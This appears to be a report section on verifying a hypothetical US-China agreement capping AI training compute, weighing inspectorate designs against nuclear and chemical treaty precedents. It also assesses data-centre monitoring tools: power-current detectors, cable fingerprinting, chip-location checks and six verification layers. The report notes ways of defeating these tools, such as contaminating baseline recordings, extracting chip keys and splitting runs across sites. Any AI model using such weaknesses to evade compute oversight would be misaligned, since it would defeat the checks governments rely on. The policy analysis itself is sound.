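Suppose sellers have delivered a million covered chips to one country. Operators declare 930,000 and can document that they scrapped 30,000 and exported 20,000. The remaining 20,000, only 2% of the total, are unaccounted for. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a cluster of these 20,000 could reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate gaps that an ordinary stocktake might ignore.

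Inspectors would then make baseline visits to check the declarations. At a large site, they could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 entries from the site's list would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. However, sampling only helps at sites the inspectors know about.

Smuggling makes the first count of chips harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips into China. Beijing might hesitate to declare chips that were imported in breach of American export controls. A one-time amnesty for chips reported in the first declaration could make the count more complete, although Washington would dislike rewarding smugglers.

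The threshold also determines how small a cluster the inventory must include. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so the first count could safely focus on larger sites, as long as nobody linked many small sites together. At a threshold of 10^25, the same chips would need less than ten months.

### How quickly should the checks begin?

Scher and colleagues propose a very fast schedule for finding and monitoring computing clusters. Authorities would start with clusters more powerful than 10,000 H100s on the first day, then reach those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would add clusters above 16 over the next two years. The largest clusters come first because they can reach a threshold soonest and are easiest to find.

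Before the "first day", governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100s, train staff and prepare secure buildings, and companies could install monitoring equipment. Even so, the timetable is much faster than that of the INF Treaty, which had only 161 sites to visit but allowed 30 days before the first baseline inspection.

An appendix to the same proposal describes a slower political route in six stages, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

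1. The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, and their governments begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. They put the full agreement into effect and bring in other countries.
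5. The world uses the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. It develops superintelligence once it has solved those problems.

The example agreement falls between the second and third stages, because it requires verified notice of large training runs but does not cap them. The US-China incident channel would belong to the second stage, but the two governments have not publicly exchanged any of the chip declarations the first stage calls for.

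The history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) supports starting small. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. A limited system creates precedents and lets both sides learn the downsides of being inspected. But a weak system can also miss serious violations. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and governments strengthened the inspections only afterwards.

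Delaying the first chip count is risky because a government that planned to cheat could use the months after signature to hide chips. Rushing the count could also cause harm. If the two countries counted broken chips differently, their totals could differ by 20,000 without any cheating. That gap could look like preparation for a secret training run, and the first dispute would begin before the inspectors had learned their jobs.

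A reasonable compromise would be to start quickly at the largest sites and treat the first months as a trial. The following timetable for the example agreement borrows the INF Treaty's intervals:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before signature | Joint trials on a rented cluster; each government counts its largest sites |
| Signature to entry into force | Voluntary notice of large runs; a preparatory team trains inspectors and tests the forms |
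| Entry into force | Declarations for sites with more than 10,000 covered chips |
| Days 30 to 90 | Baseline inspections of those sites |
| By the end of the first year | Declarations and sample inspections for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 chips |

During the first 90 days, either side could correct its chip count without penalty if it explained the error. The duty to declare training runs would apply in full from the start, because a paperwork mistake would not justify hiding a run.

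The agreement would also need a rule for runs already in progress when it came into force. If it covered only new runs, laboratories would have a reason to start their largest ones just before then. Each country could instead declare every run under way on that date and count each run's operations from its start.

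## Who checks compliance, and how is such a body built?

From 1988 to 2001, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and checked what left its gates. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. Both teams worked for their own governments.

Governments can also leave inspections to an organisation. For chemical weapons they created a new one, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty they gave the job to the IAEA in Vienna, which had existed since 1957. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise have governments do the inspections themselves, create a new organisation or use an existing one.

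### What 33 treaties show about inspectors

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in these choices by comparing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Using an arms control database at Uppsala University in Sweden, they sorted the mechanisms by whether the inspectors came from the parties themselves, a new organisation or an existing one.

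Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time, probably because a hundred countries would struggle to arrange inspections of one another and because a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's report as politics. Organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that work around the clock, at eight to nine times the rate of national inspectors.

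The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and some of its numbers are small. It covers 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9% of the two-party ones is at most four. The database also describes what negotiators agreed to, so it cannot show which inspectors caught more cheating. A treaty with many members can also work without an inspectorate. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had twelve original members, countries send their own observers to each other's stations.

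The example agreement has only two parties, and past agreements between two parties nearly always used national inspectors. But it depends on a steady flow of records from data centres, and organisations have done far more of that kind of monitoring than national inspectors have.

### Who runs the IAEA and the OPCW

Both organisations have a yearly conference of all members, a smaller board of governments that makes most of the important decisions, and a secretariat of international civil servants that does the daily work.

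| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 | 193 |
| Board | 35 governments | 41 governments |
| Who appoints the head | The board, with the conference's approval | The conference, on the board's recommendation |
| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |
| Spending on verification | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
| Inspectors | About 800 | About 100 |
| Yearly workload | Almost 3,000 field activities | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, plus other missions |

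No government has a veto on either board. However, *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) points out that the election rules guarantee seats on the IAEA board to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they can help judge whether other countries have kept it because they belong to the IAEA.

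The secretariats hire their own staff, draft the budgets and manage routine inspections without asking the board each time. Their powers differ in cases of suspected violation. The head of the IAEA can request a special inspection without a board vote and prepares the case against the suspected violator. At the OPCW, only a member government can formally accuse another. If a government demands a challenge inspection, the secretariat carries it out unless three-quarters of the board votes to stop it. Under the Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need a vote in its favour.

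Secretariats do not always use their powers. By 2020 the IAEA had carried out one special inspection, in Romania, at the Romanian government's invitation. It had asked for one other, in North Korea, which refused.

A secretariat also needs the confidence of its most powerful members. José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, was a year into his second term when the United States led a campaign to remove him in 2002. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while he blamed American anger at his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled in his favour, but by then the OPCW had a new head.

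Ties to intelligence agencies can also undermine an inspectorate. In the 1990s, a special UN commission searching Iraq for banned weapons recruited people who knew intelligence methods, which made sense for finding what the government had hidden. But the commission came to look too close to Western spy agencies, and the Security Council disbanded it. An AI inspectorate would want similar skills and run a similar risk.

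### When the largest members pay late

Both organisations bill their members every year, and wealthy countries pay most. The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's regular budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times column by two former officials. Both countries have increasingly paid late.

In May 2026 the EU (2026) said that €124.2 million of the previous year's contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. A month later the agency's head told the board that it had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half the members had not paid by then, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The financial crisis was still going on in September.

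The IAEA's main sanction for late payment is weak. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a large contributor can withhold money for many months without penalty.

Members have also kept the budget flat while giving the agency more to do. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) holds spending in 2026 at the 2025 level, with no increase for inflation. Another €159.4 million of planned work has no regular funding and depends on voluntary contributions. These contributions keep useful projects going but can give donors too much say over what the agency does.

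The OPCW is in a similar position. The OPCW (2025) budgeted for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) objected that 241 had been the normal number until a few years earlier. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of American arrears, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The gap is about €21 million, more than twice the €8-9 million the OPCW aims to keep in reserve.

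A government can be late in paying for work it supports. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had described the agencies concerned as directly advancing American security.

The example agreement would have only two contributors, the two countries that owe the IAEA the most. If either stopped paying, the secretariat would lose half its income. Suspending that country's vote would not be a remedy, because only the other government could then vote and the body would no longer be joint.

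### Hiring people who could work at an AI company

The OPCW's job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February 2026, offered about $105,000 a year. Most applicants needed an advanced degree and five years' experience. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, roughly 5 to 29 times as much. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors than for these engineers.

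The OPCW job also came with a two-year contract and a seven-year limit on total service. Such limits open posts to people from more countries and are meant to keep a bureaucracy from becoming resistant to change. They also force out experienced inspectors. Findlay thinks this is wrong for a scientific organisation, and notes that the IAEA and the Test Ban Treaty's commission can rehire former staff after a year away, while the OPCW applies its limit strictly.

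The choice is harder for an AI body. Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, so some turnover would help. But an inspector who expects to work for an AI company in two years may hesitate to offend it. A long ban on joining the industry afterwards would reduce this conflict of interest but make recruitment even harder.

A small joint secretariat could pay its engineers more. If it hired 60 engineers at $500,000 a year and 60 other staff at the OPCW inspector's salary, its payroll would be about $36 million a year, or $18 million for each government. The governments could afford that, but large pay gaps within one office would cause resentment, and $500,000 would still be at the bottom of the industry range.

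Borrowing staff would be cheaper, and governments already lend experts to the IAEA free of charge. But in AI, the best-qualified people would often come from the companies under inspection or from intelligence agencies.

Inspectors also need curiosity, which good pay won't give them. Findlay argues that IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear work partly because their organisation had come to value routine box-ticking over asking questions. An AI inspectorate that only checked whether companies had filled in their forms could miss secret work in the same way.

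### Getting authority over private companies

Each government would need its own law to let inspectors into private data centres. The United States passed such a law for chemical plants in 1998, after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The OPCW is a better model than the IAEA for this part of the job. It had the chemical industry's support from the start and has a formal forum for consulting it, while the IAEA has tended to treat governments as its only clients. AI companies would want similar access to the inspectorate, at least so that they could complain about leaks or unreasonable requests. They would also know best which records show the size of a training run and which show how the laboratory works.

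### MIRI's draft puts two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed plan for an AI inspectorate. Their agreement, which would hold back superintelligence until someone can build it safely, has four main parts:

- **Training.** A ban on new training runs above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the example agreement's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
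- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection.
- **Research.** Limits on work that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Export controls and sanctions, followed if necessary by action to disrupt a dangerous project.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though they could admit others. The council would set policy and the budget, and its members would pay for the organisation. It would also appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss the Director-General early.

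The Director-General would lead a Coalition Technical Body with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking their use and overseeing research controls. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a compute threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, pursues the same aim with a global agency much more like the OPCW. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

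| Question | US-China draft | Earlier global draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | The United States and China at first | A conference of all parties and a council of 15 |
| How do they decide? | Both must agree, and either can veto the technical body | Mostly by majority vote |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | Both governments | A majority of the council |
| Who approves a monitored training run? | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The agency; 30 days' silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
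| Who learns about declared runs? | The technical body and both governments | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Who pays? | Council members | All parties |

Scher and colleagues defend the two-country council by arguing that no AI agreement could work without the United States and China, and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. Their structure also lets each government verify compliance itself, so neither has to trust the technical body completely.

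The vetoes create a serious weakness, however. Under the article on governance, a challenge inspection needs the approval of both governments, so either could block a visit to its own data centres. The OPCW's voting rule, which requires a three-quarters majority to stop an inspection, would work better. In a council of two, that majority means both members, so neither government could block an inspection alone.

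An inspector from one country could also use site-by-site approval to delay a training run by a company from the other for commercial advantage. The example agreement avoids this problem by requiring notice of a run but not permission.

The two drafts also differ on secrecy. Sending details of every declared run to both governments lets each do its own analysis, but also gives each a detailed view of the other's industry. An agency that keeps the details to itself protects companies better but requires governments to trust it more. The IAEA withholds confidential inspection data from its own members in this way.

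Taiwan complicates any of these designs, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Uppsala's alternative: monitor first, visit second

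Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation for a treaty with many members. It would be built around a permanent monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a government asked.

In the third and most unusual layer, certain anomalies in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected country has a powerful ally.

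Automatic triggers would need to be very accurate. Suppose the network checked 500 sites every day and wrongly flagged one check in a thousand. It would produce about 180 false alarms a year, close to the number of industry inspections the OPCW planned for 2026. An intermediate step, such as a request for an explanation within a few days, could resolve most of them before inspectors were sent.

Findlay reports that governments have so far preferred to treat each suspected violation as a separate case, and warns that they may hesitate to find anyone guilty if a severe penalty follows automatically. This objection to automatic rules is weaker for automatic inspections, which only gather facts.

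### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and others have suggested the IAEA as a possible model. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, sees value in the idea but lists several problems with it. Governments created the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable danger. The agency also relies on powerful countries to act on its findings, as does the OPCW, which monitors the ban on chemical weapons. In 2021, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization for using these weapons, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council.

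Wasil replies that inspectors provide trustworthy information even when governments fail to act on it. An AI agreement also might not need to last forever. If it held for 10 or 30 years, researchers could use the time to learn how to control advanced systems.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors might therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much harder than identifying a chemical.

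Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the IAEA's way of handling this offers a partial answer. Its inspectors measure how much uranium a country has and how enriched it is, so they do not need to judge anyone's intentions. Under the example agreement, inspectors would likewise count chips and operations. This keeps their job manageable, although the number of operations is becoming a less reliable measure of how capable a model is.

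The IAEA model fits AI worst on the question of who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, offer only the civilian sites they choose. A US-China agreement on AI would have to cover both countries' most advanced work, so its inspections would be closer to those that American and Soviet inspectors carried out at each other's missile bases.

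### The case for a small joint secretariat

Washington and Moscow managed without a joint inspectorate because their officers visited military sites that the two governments controlled. Private data centres, by contrast, hold the secrets of many companies and their customers. American and Chinese cloud companies would strongly resist handing their records to officials who report to the other country's government. A joint staff with its own secrecy rules might be easier to accept, though neither side would trust it fully. Findlay cites a claim that Iraq once tried to plant its own people inside the IAEA.

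Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint inspection agency that accounts for their nuclear materials. Both countries had pursued secret nuclear work under military rule, and the civilian governments that followed created the agency. Two commissioners from each country oversee it, and each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. The IAEA also carries out its own checks, which gives other countries a reason to believe the results. However, Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry when they created the agency, unlike the United States and China today.

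A bilateral office might also conflict with China's public position. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led from Beijing with a co-leader at Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. But a small office could start work while governments argued about a large one, and add members later. The IAEA also grew into its role, taking on most of its present work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than ten years after it was founded.

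For the example agreement, the two governments could set up the secretariat like this:

- **Leadership.** The top post alternates each year between an American and a Chinese official, with a deputy from the other country.
- **Money.** Both governments pay two years in advance into an account that the secretariat can draw on without further approval.
- **Staff.** Each country supplies half the inspectors. Engineers receive something close to industry pay and may not join a company they have inspected for a year after leaving.
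- **Powers.** Routine visits need no vote. A disputed inspection goes ahead unless both governments vote to stop it.
- **Information.** The secretariat keeps company records in a secure facility and sends both capitals the same short report, stating whether the declared runs match the records and chip counts.

Under this design, the secretariat would report facts and leave accusations to the governments. Either government could still order its data centres to refuse entry, but the other would find out at once.

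## How could inspectors check data centres without exposing secrets?

Most arms control inspections are routine. Inspectors compare what a party has declared with what they find on site, and no party has to accuse another of a violation. A joint US-China secretariat would spend most of its time on these inspections, and would have to carry them out inside private data centres that hold company, customer and sometimes military secrets.

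### Eighteen visits a year

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, each country could make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were for sites that held only undeployed ones.

At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, but each had to have its own cover, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

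A few random checks can expose large-scale cheating. If a fifth of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten checks would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred had, the chance would have been below 10%. Missing cheating on that smaller scale was tolerable because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of that size.

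START I allowed 28 inspections a year for 70 sites in four countries. New START allowed only 18, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that there were only 35 Russian sites to inspect, and that each visit to a base with deployed weapons checked data that had previously taken two visits to check.

Between visits, the two countries notified each other when weapons moved or their status changed. When a missile left a factory, for example, notice was due within 48 hours. By 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,200 notices, according to the U.S. State Department, and both had used all 18 inspections in the first year. Inspectors knew from the notices what they should find at a base, and each government could also check by satellite.

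### Watching a factory gate

Verifying the INF Treaty required closer monitoring at Votkinsk. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Both travelled in sealed canisters, so inspectors could not tell from the outside which one a train was carrying.

The treaty therefore let American inspectors watch the gate permanently. They worked 12-hour shifts, day and night, and lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres. An American nurse recalled in the history hosted by FAS that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound and accept an escort. At the matching site in Utah, Soviet inspectors checked vehicles carrying missile stages or cargo above the agreed size of 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

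The Americans also brought CargoScan, a machine that could X-ray passing railcars. In February 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about its safety, its operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched it in a building until 9 March, when plant officials removed it. Two more missiles left the same day without a scan.

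The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. It was in use by the end of the month.

The two governments had already accepted X-rays in principle, but operating details still caused a diplomatic dispute. An AI agreement could avoid some of this trouble by settling who stores a sensor's readings, and for how long, before anyone installs it. The START I inspection rules, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, show how much there is to settle. They include separate annexes on covered objects, size criteria and radiation detectors.

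### Accounting for plutonium

The IAEA's routine work is closer to accounting. Each nuclear facility sends it an itemised list of material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. Inspectors count items, weigh some of them and take samples. Seals and cameras help show that nothing has moved between visits.

They then calculate a material balance:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

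If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 80 left. If inspectors measure 79.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The gap may come from theft, material stuck in pipes or an inaccurate scale, so inspectors compare it with the expected measurement error.

The IAEA uses two standards to decide how intensively to inspect. The first is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The second is the timeliness goal, which sets how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing: one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a country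 would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

Accounting for plutonium becomes difficult at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there need cameras, seals and checks during production as well as a yearly balance.

### Correct declarations can still be incomplete

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked whether a country's declarations were correct. Iraq's were largely correct but incomplete. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre the IAEA had been visiting regularly.

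The IAEA also began to ask whether declarations were complete, which weighing material more accurately could not show, because inspectors cannot weigh material at sites they do not know about. In 1997 its board approved a model for an additional agreement with each country, known as the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

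The IAEA also compares declarations with outside information, including intelligence that governments volunteer. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review by hand.

Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, though the record would not include a secret site that nobody ever found. But the weaker system's failures were eventually discovered, which is some reason to think the reforms helped.

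### The same steps in a data centre

The example agreement would need a version of each nuclear step.

| Step | Nuclear inspections | Example agreement | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Lists of nuclear material | Lists of covered chips | Ordinary inspections could do it |
| Record | Operators' accounts and notices | Tamper-evident records of chip use | Billing records; stronger versions need work |
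| Confirm | Weighing, samples, seals, cameras | Repeated calculations, sensors, network taps | Early tests and designs |
| Search | Intelligence, satellites, particle samples | Chip sales, satellites, electricity use, informants | The tools exist; their reach is uncertain |

Counting chips is the easiest check. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in, and could install cameras to check that no chips left unannounced. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answered servers at known places. But this method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

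Krawec rates compulsory hardware lists as hard to introduce soon because no authority can demand them. The example agreement would remove this main objection by creating such an authority.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and hardware types for billing. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), this is among the few that governments could use today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and private clusters may not produce bills at all. To make such records tamper-evident, an operator could include in each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that any later change would cause a mismatch. This would not detect an entry that was false when the operator wrote it.

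Finding undeclared sites is difficult because developers are learning to spread one training run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites, which is another reason to track chips from the factory.

### Confirming what the chips did

Inspectors could check the record of a training run by repeating part of the work. Developers save copies of a model during training. Inspectors could pick two copies at random, rerun the calculations between them and check whether they got the same result. If 5% of the recorded stretches were false, and inspectors detected a false stretch whenever they reran it, 60 random reruns would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The reruns would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the model, and none exists yet.

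Inspectors could measure electric current, which reveals much less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of permitted activity, which was answering users' requests and sitting idle, and then flagged anything else without having been given any examples of AI training.

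The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier methods, which learned from examples of training, did well on ordinary work but much worse on some disguises they had not seen, and one detected only 43% of samples in its worst case.

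The system is not ready to be installed everywhere. The model in the test was tiny by current standards, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to the detector. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work at the start. If an operator contaminates them, the monitor can fail to detect training. Kimpson also recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separate monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting an inspector.

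Another design monitors the cables that leave the building, much as inspectors at Votkinsk monitored the gate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that fingerprints all data entering or leaving a cluster. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. This would make it hard to smuggle out a secretly trained model through the cables, though inspectors would still have to stop people from carrying disks out. The design uses simple optical splitters, so neither country has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

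Cryptography may eventually let an operator prove a claim without showing the underlying data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method for proving that a particular model produced a given response, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But the method covers inference (the use of a finished model), while the example agreement is about training.

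Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues that it is probably easier to show that chips only run permitted models than to show that training stays below a limit. A complete pause on training could rely on the easier check, but the example agreement needs the harder one because it lets laboratories continue training.

### Six layers of checking

No single tool has to do all the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that the operator produced the model as claimed and that the model has the required properties. For undeclared uses, they must account for all the time on known chips and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

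| Layer | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log a chip's own activity for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Estimate total computation from signals such as power use | Needs trusted clusters for analysis |
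| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | Hard for others to check |

Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so an evader would have to get past all of them. But only the last three, which depend on people, could begin soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more research and testing.

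Shih and colleagues group the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard the three as complementary. Plausible examples are, respectively, a visit by an auditor, a cryptographic proof and a sensor on a power cable. They also stress the need to first turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. For example, "This company trains safely" is too vague for any inspector, but it could be replaced with a specific claim such as "These 40,000 chips ran only the declared job in March."

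Estimates of how long the research will take depend on the tool. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely count their own operations, and another four years for them to spread widely. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme involves adding simple monitoring hardware to existing data centres and building one facility that both sides have checked, so it would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

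An agreement signed this month would have neither. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause on training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. The example agreement cannot rely on a shutdown. In its first years it would depend on chip counts, company records, interviews and intelligence, with sensors on trial at a few sites.

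### How quickly must the checks report?

The answer depends on how long a forbidden run would take:

*time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)*

A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, performs the 400 trillion operations a second assumed so far. With 100,000 such chips, the run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

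| Chips | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days |

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. If the two governments want to be able to stop an undeclared run on 100,000 chips by its halfway point, they have about 14 days from the start. If inspectors need three days to get into the site and the governments need a week to consult and respond, about four days remain to detect and report the run. Weekly records would be too slow, since a run could start just after one report and continue for seven days before the next. Daily records would leave about three days for analysis.

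A site with 10,000 chips would reach the halfway point after 145 days, so monthly records would be enough. With a million chips, it would take about 35 hours, and inspectors would not have arrived by then. Sites that large would need continuous monitoring and a response agreed in advance, so that no one had to wait for a diplomatic meeting.

If inspectors applied the IAEA's one-month goal for fresh plutonium, a warning would come at about the time the 100,000-chip run finished. New START's 48-hour notices would fit better, because the cluster would complete only 7% of the run in that time. Kimpson's three-second delay suggests that good sensors could be much faster than either, and most of the delay would then come from people deciding what to do.

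Halfway through training is also an arbitrary point, because laboratories save copies of a model throughout the run and an unfinished copy may already be useful. Daley says a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

The same arithmetic yields something like a significant quantity for the example agreement. At these speeds, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 64 million hours of declared work and 5 million of idle time, 3 million are unexplained, which is about 4% of what a forbidden run would need. Inspectors would have reason to ask the operator about the gap, but not to raise an alarm.

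In a country with a million covered chips, a 1% error would leave 88 million chip-hours a year unexplained. As with plutonium, a violation could be hidden in the yearly total, so inspectors would also need to check whether the missing hours were scattered across thousands of ordinary faults or concentrated at one site for months. They should probably assume that a skilled evader could use more than 40% of each chip's capacity, and so would need fewer chip-hours.

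### When inspection becomes espionage

All of this requires access, and access can reveal things unrelated to compliance. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A government needs to see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access satisfies one side without endangering the other, they won't reach a deal, even when both would prefer the limits to an arms race.

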